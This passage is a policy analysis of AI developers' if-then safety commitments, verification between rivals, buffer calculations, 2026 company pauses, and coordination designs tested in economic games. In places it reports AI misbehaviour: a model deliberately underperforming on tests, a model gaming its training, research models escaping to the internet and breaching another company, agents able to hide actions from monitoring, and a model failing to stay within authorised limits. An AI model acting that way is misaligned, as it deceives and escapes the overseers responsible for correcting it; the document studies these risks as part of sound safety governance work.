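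In all these models, the shared information is true. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet government hoped the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete. Instead, the Americans built more missiles. By the time they learned in 1961 that they had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race if it had credibly shared its true capabilities.

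An AI company may exaggerate its models' abilities to impress investors or discourage rivals, and may understate them to avoid restrictions. It can mislead people even if every number it publishes is accurate. For example, a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten. If its developer runs the ten-attempt test five times, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one test will show no more than one success, and the developer can publish that result and omit the others.

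Rivals would need to check more than the arithmetic:

| What rivals need to know | How they could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the model it actually uses | Compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights | Better tools that the developer adds after the test |
| It reported every test | Have it register tests beforehand and inspect its computer logs | Tests on computers that inspectors don't know about |
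| The test brought out the model's full ability | Let independent testers choose their own prompts and tools | A model that deliberately does badly |
| It has no stronger model in reserve | Track how it uses its large computing clusters | Improvements that need little computing power |

If every company had to publish results from the same test on the same day each quarter, it would be easier to notice when one withheld them. A missing result would then be a warning sign, whereas a company that publishes whenever it likes can blame commercial secrecy for the gap.

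Testers could run confidential questions on the developer's own computers and leave with only the agreed scores. The developer's weights and the testers' questions would both stay private, but each side would have to trust that the computers were running the right software. Cryptographic methods can also find the highest of several companies' scores without revealing the others, but they can't detect whether a company entered a false score.

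If a company needs to delay publishing a report, it can immediately release a digital fingerprint of it. When the full report appears, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the company hasn't changed the report since then. The fingerprint doesn't show that the report was honest, or that the company didn't prepare several versions and publish the most convenient one.

Verification between rival states is harder, because inspectors might be spies and a government can hide work in military facilities. Patell and Guest argue that a promise of restraint is credible only if even an aggressive state would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. A state that lets foreign inspectors into its computing centres risks revealing things it would rather hide. Even so, inspectors could test every model they were shown and still miss a stronger one kept secret.

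## If-then commitments and triggers that come too late

Even if rivals could verify each other's test results, they would still have to decide what to do about them. With an if-then commitment, a developer decides this before it has a dangerous model and a commercial reason to release it. But if the developer starts work on a safeguard only when a test shows the danger, the safeguard may not be ready in time.

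### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky (2024) gives a detailed example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He helped develop the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

| Part | In Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a university education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. |
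| Test | Anything from laboratory work with a harmless substitute to questions that are easier than the real task |
| Safeguard | Determined users reliably fail to get this help from the model, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights |
| Deadline | Before the developer deploys the model or, for the protection of the weights, before it stores the model |
| If the safeguard isn't ready | The developer neither deploys nor stores the model until it is |

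The deadline for protecting the weights is the hardest to meet. A developer that finds the dangerous capability in a finished model already has the weights it promised not to store. Karnofsky therefore expects that developers would have to pause when they see warning signs, before a model reaches that capability. To do that, they need a buffer between the trigger and the level they believe is dangerous.

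Developers also need to know what to test for. Karnofsky suggests having a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat while they work on harmless laboratory tasks. The conversations would show where expert help matters most, and testers could turn them into quick questions for real models. Testers could do this before any model was good enough to replace the expert.

### Why sceptics might sign

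Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million. One company thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of needing the safeguard within two years, and another puts its own chance at 10 per cent. If they promise to build it now, each pays $100 million. If they promise to build it only when a test shows the dangerous capability, the expected cost is $90 million for the worried company and $10 million for the sceptical one. The sceptical company therefore gives up little by signing, and the worried company gets its promise to build the safeguard if a test proves it wrong.

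Transformer made a similar case for using such commitments in regulation. Until there was evidence of danger, companies would face no restrictions and would only have to write a plan and keep testing. But it warned that lawmakers might be too late if they waited until a model had the dangerous capability and then took another 24 months to pass a law.

The commitment can also help a company plan. If the company expects a dangerous model in two years, it knows how long its security team has to prepare. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. Karnofsky hopes companies will compete to build good safeguards if they can't release their best models without them.

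An if-then commitment works only if the trigger gives the company enough notice. If the safeguard takes longer to build than the time between the trigger and the danger, a sceptical company has to start work before seeing the evidence it asked for.

### The argument that the trigger comes too late

The objection to if-then commitments has three premises:

1. Developers notice a dangerous capability only some time after a model has it.
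2. Safeguards take time to put in place.
3. People often wait even after a warning.

If the trigger is the dangerous capability itself, late detection and slow safeguards are enough to leave people unprotected for a time, and waiting to act leaves them unprotected for longer.

The evidence that notice comes late is from the companies. The threshold experiments provide none, because every warning in them was true and players read it as soon as it applied. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers, such as letting the model reason before answering, though it judged the risk that it had badly underestimated its models to be low. In 2026, however, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in that summer's incidents.

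Protection takes time in the games because the rules capped payments per round, so this is an assumption of the experiments rather than a finding. For AI, the best evidence is how long real projects have taken. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, so even with that much effort the work took two or three months. The effort also missed the tests that outside companies were running on Anthropic's models, where the breaches disclosed in July took place.

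The experiments give mixed evidence about waiting. Precise warnings made players contribute more, though often not enough, while a vague warning had no reliable effect, so it would be wrong to say that people generally ignore warnings. Similarly, OpenAI did too little when its models reached the internet in May, but in August it restricted work on Astra within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical.

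None of these games let players bind themselves in advance to pay more if a warning came, so the experiments show how people respond to a warning without an if-then commitment. Applying the results to developers who have made such a commitment is an analogy, and a good commitment might make them respond faster.

### Working out the buffer

The size of the buffer depends on four quantities. Let t be the time between tests, r the time needed to analyse and report a result, L the lead time for the safeguard, and d the time in which the capability doubles. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test. The developer doesn't find out until t + r later, and the safeguard takes another L. Over that time the capability grows by a factor of:

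2^((t + r + L)/d)

The trigger must be below the dangerous level by at least the factor the capability could grow before the safeguard is ready. If a developer tests every three months, takes one month to report and needs six months for the safeguard, and the capability doubles every four months, that factor is 2^(10/4), or about 5.7.

Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours. The trigger should then be at 100/5.7, or about 17.7 hours.

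| Months since the last test below the trigger | What happens | Time horizon of the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A test finds a model just below the trigger | 17.7 hours |
| 3 | The next test finds that models have passed it | 30 hours |
| 4 | The developer reports the result and starts on the safeguard | 35 hours |
| 10 | The safeguard is ready | 100 hours |

If the developer had set the trigger at 100 hours, models could have reached 566 hours by the time the safeguard was ready, and they would have been dangerous for ten months.

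The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Required factor |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| Test every month | 4 |
| Test every six months | 9.5 |
| Safeguard takes 12 months | 16 |
| Safeguard needs a law that takes 24 months | 128 |
| Capability doubles every three months | 10.1 |
| Capability doubles every seven months | 2.7 |

Saving a month has the same effect whether it comes from testing, reporting or building the safeguard. But more frequent testing can help only up to a point. Even a developer that tested continuously and reported instantly would need a factor of 2.8 to cover six months of lead time.

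Tests can also underestimate a model. METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval went up to 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. If a test might be wrong by that much, the developer should multiply the buffer by 3.5, from 5.7 to about 20, which would lower the trigger in the example from 17.7 hours to five. GPT-5.6 Sol's score falls between those two triggers, so it would set off the commitment only if the developer allowed for measurement error.

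If the test turns out to have been accurate, the extra allowance makes the safeguard ready about seven months early. That is a modest burden if the safeguard is better security, but a large one if the company has promised to stop training.

### When today's models are already past the trigger

The buffer weakens the commitment's appeal to sceptics. In the earlier forecasting example, danger could begin anywhere from 4 to 64 times today's level of capability. With a buffer of 5.7, someone who expects danger at 64 times today's level would put the trigger at about 11 times today's level, and could sign without having to act yet. Someone who expects danger at 4 times today's level would put the trigger at 0.7 times, which today's models have already passed, so the second person is asking the first to act now.

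They still agree that a dangerous model would need safeguards. But they can no longer avoid arguing about how close the danger is, because where to put the trigger depends on the answer.

A promise to pause can reduce the buffer a developer needs. If the developer stops increasing its models' capability as soon as it reports that they have passed the trigger, they don't improve during the lead time. The buffer then has to cover only the three months between tests and the month of reporting, so the factor falls from 5.7 to 2. This works for the whole group only if the other developers pause too. Otherwise, a rival's models may reach the dangerous level while the first developer is still building its safeguard.

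Anthropic's original 2023 policy combined a buffer with a pause. According to Karnofsky, the company planned to test its models each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training efficiency) rose fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model passing the trigger just after one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. Anthropic would then pause unless the safeguards were ready.

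A fourfold increase used up most of that buffer and left room for growth of only 6/4, or 1.5 times. At ninefold growth per year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration, the remaining room would last just over two months. That could have been enough time to finish testing, but not to build a safeguard that took six months, so the plan relied on the pause.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. Its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a sixfold margin, and it didn't think anyone could yet predict the right margin with confidence. It also doubled the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Under the formula, the extra three months raise the required factor by about 70 per cent.

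### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause ended in February 2026, when the company replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Version 2.2 still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this hasn't happened yet. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that have passed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

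| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
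| A rival is close behind with weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The situation in the last row may be the most likely. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with similar cyber abilities, so neither had a long lead. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Shared evaluations could help, because a company needs to know about its rivals' models and safeguards to keep a promise that depends on them.

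If every company made the same promise to delay once all its rivals were careful, each might wait for the others to go first. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, two players failed in this way when neither would contribute until the other had. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead could break such a deadlock, but not when several companies are tied for the lead.

These promises to delay also don't depend on whether a model can help make weapons. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its pause commitment without lowering any existing protections. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because rivals would create similar risks anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

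Developers could make an exception for careless rivals without giving up their general promise to stop. Karnofsky quotes wording METR once suggested for a developer with strong reason to think others were moving ahead with comparably dangerous models. The developer could continue only after exhausting other ways to reduce the risk, and would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Stopping would still be the default, whereas Anthropic's new policy lets the company continue unless one of the conditions for a delay applies.

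OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors lets the company relax its safeguards, and has less to do with pauses. If two companies had this clause, each could lower its standards in response to the other, but would have to do so publicly. The clause also requires a company to confirm what its rival has done, which protects against acting on a rumour.

Anthropic's case is strongest when a rival would certainly continue, because a careful company that paused would then lose its position without preventing the danger. But nobody knows what a rival will do, and a firm promise to pause may be one of the few things, besides an actual delay, that could persuade it to pause too.

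### What made companies stop in 2026

AI companies slowed or stopped work several times in 2026, but rarely because a model had reached a danger level defined in advance.

| When | What the company did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was gaming its training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Flawed environments, and accidental training on models' private reasoning |
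| April to early summer | Anthropic moved staff to security and paused most new features | More capable models and wider use of agents, but no formal threshold |
| After the July incident | OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| August | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Breaches during tests |
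| From 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| September onwards | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly in internal safety tests |

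Only the restrictions on Astra from 7 August followed directly from a defined capability level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the breach and Astra's abilities, but two weeks later OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the breach.

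The companies chose what to disclose, so the table may leave out other pauses. But it makes sense that incidents would prompt action more often. OpenAI didn't have to interpret a word like "many" to know that its agents had broken into another company. An incident at one company can also prompt action at another. Anthropic has confirmed that OpenAI's disclosure led it to start the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own breaches.

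Incidents are poor triggers for commitments meant to prevent catastrophes, because the first incident could be a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, so it served as a warning. But it happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so a commitment that took effect only at that level would not have prevented it.

A lower trigger might not have helped either if the safeguards had the same gaps. Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses of its models that it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run and test that involved tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

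This is a small if-then commitment with a clear deadline, and staff must stop unless they can show that nothing is wrong. It also avoids most of the delay in the buffer formula, because the monitors check models continuously. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. But monitoring can only catch a model doing something dangerous, so OpenAI can't use it to learn months ahead that a future model will be able to.

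### How much notice OpenAI had with Astra

Astra is the best available test of a capability trigger. OpenAI rated the model Critical 25 days after first announcing it, and at the same time judged its safeguards sufficient for release. By then, according to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group at first.

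The final safeguards therefore took less than four weeks, compared with six months in the buffer example. But OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber protections since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in that area. Measured from February, the lead time was about seven months.

The High level thus worked as an early trigger for the Critical one, giving OpenAI about six months' notice before the company could no longer rule out Critical. If it had done nothing in that time, it would have needed much longer in August. OpenAI had acted early in biology too. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level there, it described the safeguards it was preparing.

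This case is encouraging, but OpenAI both rated the model and decided its own safeguards were good enough. Its security was also less complete than it had hoped. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August after introducing new requirements, and within a month another model had reached the internet.

Companies also act earlier when the action takes little effort. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had passed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It therefore committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model had passed the threshold. A report takes a few people's time. Anthropic didn't make a similar promise to stop training when it was unsure whether a model had passed the threshold.

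### Since October

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 74 days after it discovered the Hugging Face breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the September escape involved a configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed previously unknown flaws they found.

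Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. If a safeguard has an unknown flaw when the developer declares it ready, the work isn't finished and the real lead time is longer than the developer thinks.

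In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal uses that involved tools. It acknowledged that its new safety reviews slowed releases.

OpenAI also confirmed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) had reported in September that the problem was the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised limits. A danger level based only on capability could have missed this, since a model can become less obedient without becoming more capable.

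The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra came in time to stop its planned public release in October, but OpenAI had already created the model, so it still had to contain it and protect its weights.

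## Commitment designs that bring action forward

An early trigger gives developers time to prepare, but they can still waste it. They are more likely to use that time if they lose something by delaying well before the final deadline, or if they have to justify going ahead rather than pausing. Researchers have tested a few such arrangements in laboratory games, and AI companies tried or proposed several in 2026.

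### Intermediate targets

In 2011, Milinski and colleagues added an earlier deadline to their ten-round game. Groups of six still had to pay €120 in total, with each player paying up to €4 a round. Rich players each had €40 to spend and a separate endowment of €60, while poor players had €20 and €30. Players kept whatever they didn't pay, but if the group missed the target, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing their endowments.

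Some groups also had to reach €60 by the end of round 5. If they didn't, each of the last five rounds brought a 20 per cent chance of a "climate event" that took a tenth of everyone's money. Groups that missed the target would face one event on average, which would cost a poor player who had paid nothing about €5.

| Group | Reached €120 without the earlier target | Reached €120 with it |
|---|---|---|
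| Six rich players | All | All |
| Three rich and three poor | 60% | Two-thirds |
| Six poor players | None of 8 | 3 of 9 |

This small penalty made people pay earlier. Payments peaked in round 5, and significantly more of the poor and mixed groups had €60 by then. In mixed groups, the rich players made up for what the poor ones didn't pay. The effect on the final target is much less certain, because three successes out of nine against none out of eight could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test). Payments also fell after the first deadline. Even with the earlier deadline, six poor players could reach €120 only by paying all their spending money.

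A group that met the first target could still reach the final one, since a group with €60 after five rounds needs only half the maximum payment in each remaining round.

An AI company could similarly promise to finish half the work of protecting its model weights within six months, and to limit its training if it misses the deadline. In the experiment, a computer applied the penalty automatically, but a company that sets its own milestones can ignore a missed one or choose easy ones that do little for security.

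### Pledges revised at fixed dates

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested whether groups do better if players announce their plans and later revise them. The experiment put 240 students in groups of six, with a target of €120 and a 50 per cent chance of losing everything if the group fell short. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds, either taking the same amount from every player or taking the maximum from half of them and nothing from the rest. In half of the groups, players then made non-binding pledges about what they would pay, and pledged again after round 7.

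| Start of the game | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal payments | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Altogether, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Tavoni and colleagues describe this improvement as dramatic, but with so few groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 11 per cent of the time even if pledges made no difference.

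Players mostly kept their pledges. For the last three rounds, groups with an equal start pledged €29.60 on average and paid €30, while those with an unequal start pledged €32.60 and paid €31.80. Players who strayed further from their pledges were more likely to be in a group that failed. The broken pledges may not have caused the failures, since people have less reason to keep paying when their group is already falling short.

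These players all knew the threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, players who faced a very uncertain threshold pledged generously but gave only about half of what they pledged, so pledges alone probably won't solve the problem of an uncertain threshold.

Hurlstone and colleagues recommend making new pledges after a precise warning. Revising pledges on fixed dates avoids arguments about whether a warning is precise enough to count, but the dates must be close together. If capability doubles every four months, a pledge made in January will apply to models eight times as capable by the end of the year. AI companies could revise their pledges every quarter and again after any serious incident.

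They may still disagree about who should give up more. In the experiment, 90 per cent of the players who started poorer thought richer players should pay more from then on, but only 62 per cent of the richer players agreed. The leading AI company and its closest rival could disagree in the same way about which of them should slow down.

### Planning for the dangerous end of the range

Developers could prepare as though danger began at the lowest threshold in the range of possibilities, rather than in the middle. If danger were equally likely to begin anywhere from 50 to 90 on a capability scale, they would have safeguards ready before any model reached 50. Waiting until 54 would leave a 10 per cent chance of being too late.

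None of the experiments imposed this rule, but four groups in the chip game followed it when the range was narrow. No group did when the range was wider. People can apparently coordinate on the safe end when the range is narrow enough for self-interest to keep them there. When the range is wider than that, each developer would gain by going a little further than agreed, so the rule would need enforcement.

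Somebody also has to decide where the low end of the range is. Suppose five institutes think danger could begin at capability scores as low as 40, 50, 55, 60 and 65. Using the lowest estimate lets one institute hold up every developer, but ignoring it may mean dismissing the only institute that has noticed a real danger. Before deciding, developers could ask that institute to publish its reasons and let the other four respond.

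The best models may already be past the dangerous end of the range. A developer with a model at 60 might agree to start security work immediately, but would probably refuse to withdraw the model because of an estimate it doubts. The rule is therefore easier to apply to preparations than to stopping.

### Safeguards that apply by default

Most if-then commitments start with few restrictions and add safeguards when a test shows danger. Developers can instead start with the safeguards and relax them only when there is enough evidence that doing so is safe. If the evidence is late or unclear, the protection is already in place, so the buffer doesn't have to cover the time needed to build the safeguards.

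That evidence can take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI wants to apply them to AI training as well as deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation.

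卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the process would work:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are good enough.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
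4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
5. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they start a plan to pause all the affected training.

OpenAI was still putting these steps into practice when it published them. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the steps cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people start using the model.

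The best evidence on default safeguards comes from OpenAI's pause in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used smaller training runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest one. The default made OpenAI wait but didn't prevent the September escape. OpenAI itself decided when it had enough evidence, and smaller runs may not reveal problems that appear only in larger ones.

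The vetoes could help with this. If three reviewers each had a 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would spot it 88 per cent of the time. But reviewers who work for the same company and read the same document will probably miss many of the same flaws, so an outside reviewer with a veto would add more protection than another executive.

### "I will if you will"

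Companies that will hold back only if their rivals do can end up waiting for one another. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism that avoids this by having everyone state their conditions in advance. Each player names the smallest total number of contributors, including themselves, at which they are willing to contribute. The mechanism then picks the largest group whose members' conditions are all met.

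Suppose three developers each have $10 and must either keep it or contribute it all. Each $10 contribution gives every developer $4. A developer that contributes alone loses $6, so in an ordinary public goods game nobody contributes. But if all three contribute, each ends up with $12.

Under the mechanism, a developer that names 1 will contribute regardless of what the others do. One that names 3 will contribute only if all three do, and one that names 4 will never contribute.

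| A names | B names | C names | Who contributes | What A, B and C end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | All three | $12, $12, $12 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Nobody | $10, $10, $10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | All three | $12, $12, $12 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | A | $4, $14, $14 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | A and B | $8, $8, $18 |

Naming 3 is safe because a developer that does so never ends up with less than $10. It also gives the others a reason to join. If A and B both name 3, C can't benefit from their contributions without making its own, because the deal collapses if C names 4.

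Reischmann (2015) notes in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* that the players can still get stuck if nobody is willing to contribute, as happens in the example if all three name 4. But any of them can switch to 3 at no risk, whereas the first to contribute in an ordinary game loses $6.

In Reischmann and Oechssler's laboratory experiment, people contributed significantly more under this mechanism than when they simply chose whether to give. They played repeatedly, and the stable outcomes matched the theory even when players valued the contributions differently and didn't know how much others valued them.

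The mechanism doesn't always bring everyone in. If each $10 contributed gave every developer $6 instead of $4, A and B would get $12 each by contributing without C. C would stay out, because it would get $22 that way and only $18 by joining. A couldn't force C to join by naming 3, because the deal with B would collapse and A would be left with $10. But if C could cross the AI threshold alone, A and B would gain nothing from a deal without C, so both would have good reason to insist on all three.

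The experiment's mechanism also put the promises into effect immediately. But AI developers that promise to hold back for a year could break the deal after three months, so the others would need a way to check. The developers would also have to define what counts as holding back. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggested that Anthropic release no new Opus or Mythos models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.2 in November, which would have broken such a promise unless one of the exceptions applied.

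In 2024, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a similar arrangement for states, called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide what counts as too close. Developers could still build general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, which the Observatory gives as the limit for nuclear reactors.

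Sceptics would give up little at first by signing the treaty, because the Observatory considered the AI of 2024 far below the dangerous level. One reader asked whether this meant racing up to that level and hoping to stop there. A buffer below the dangerous level would meet that objection but make the treaty harder for sceptics to sign.

The proposed risk limit would be even harder to apply. A risk of 0.002 per cent a year means one loss of control every 50,000 years on average. A regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without an accident, added up over all similar systems, to confirm that with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, so it would have to rely on safety cases. The Observatory also expected the signatories to verify each other's compliance, but its short proposal didn't explain how.

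### Penalties from outside

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, discourages countries from staying out by banning members from trading controlled chemicals with non-members, unless those countries show that they follow the rules anyway. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, so early members knew they wouldn't be acting alone. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

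Suppose a country gains $30 million a year by staying outside a treaty but loses $5 million in trade with each member. With four members, it loses $20 million and stays out. With eight, it would lose $40 million, so it joins. The trade losses turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which other countries also want to join once there are more than six members.

A penalty can work even if nobody learns more about where danger begins. In the chip game, a fine of more than €0.20 per chip would have removed the gain from holding back when the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160. With a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have had to exceed €0.80.

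innovations-report's *Penalizing free-riders* describes a game-theory study, led by Jobst Heitzig, in which the threat of penalties for missing emissions targets could sustain long-term cooperation. The Montreal Protocol is evidence from the real world, but it had other advantages. Companies developed substitutes for the chemicals, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

Countries in an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to those outside it. This would hurt only countries that couldn't make their own or buy them elsewhere. Members would lose sales too, so outsiders might doubt that they would carry out the threat. Members would also need evidence of what an outsider was doing before they could punish it fairly.

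Patell and Guest identify two further problems with promises between states. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government that sincerely promises restraint may also change its mind or lose power. A ban on chip sales partly avoids the first problem because it can slow a country down before it becomes so powerful.

A law can serve the same purpose within one country. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. The company plans to support state laws until Congress passes such requirements.

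### The 2026 proposals

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could start on embedded evaluators on its own, but the other two depend on rivals and governments.

Later that month, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord with no legal force. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. In November, OpenAI presented its agreements with evaluators as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz sees this as an apparent retreat from that promise, the stronger of the two commitments.

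Also in September, researchers including key people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned that AI might soon automate its own development. According to Mowshowitz, they asked the government to find out quickly what was happening inside the companies. This would improve the evidence but commit nobody to act on it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

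Pachocki's November proposal for common limits combines default safeguards with reciprocal promises. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle exactly what progress developers would have to make in monitoring before passing a limit, how to measure that progress, or who would check it.

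The limit also needs a fair measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A company that split the same text into 30 per cent more tokens would have a log-perplexity of 0.58 instead of 0.76 for equally good predictions. It would appear to have passed Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 without being any more capable. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring prediction error per character.

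| Proposal | Closest design | What is conditional | Who could verify it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator promises by Anthropic and OpenAI | Public pledges | Little; Anthropic promised first and OpenAI followed | The evaluators, within their agreed access | No |
| Amodei's other two steps | Reciprocal promises | They need rivals and governments to take part | Depends on what they agree | Not yet |
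| White House accord | Default safeguards | Little; it mainly covers standing controls | Outside auditors | No |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Default safeguards | A run needs an approved safety case | Internal overseers and auditors | Only under OpenAI's own rules |
| Pachocki's common limits | Default safeguards and reciprocal promises | Going past a limit requires better monitoring | Nobody named yet | No |
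| OpenAI's call for national rules | Outside enforcement | Requirements depend on capability | Depends on the law | Only if Congress acts |

### The evidence each design needs

A company can show that it has finished a security project without knowing where AI becomes dangerous, but someone has to estimate a range before the company can prepare for the dangerous end of it.

| Design | What the parties must share | What they can still disagree about |
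|---|---|---|
| Intermediate targets | Proof that each has completed the agreed stage | Exactly when danger will arrive |
| Revised pledges | What each has done since its last pledge, and any new test results | How much each should eventually give up |
| Dangerous end of the range | The earliest level at which danger could begin, and the reasons for that estimate | The odds within the range |
| Default safeguards | Evidence that a model and its safeguards are safe enough to proceed | Where exactly danger begins |
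| Reciprocal promises | Who has accepted, on what conditions, and whether they are holding back | Why each has accepted |
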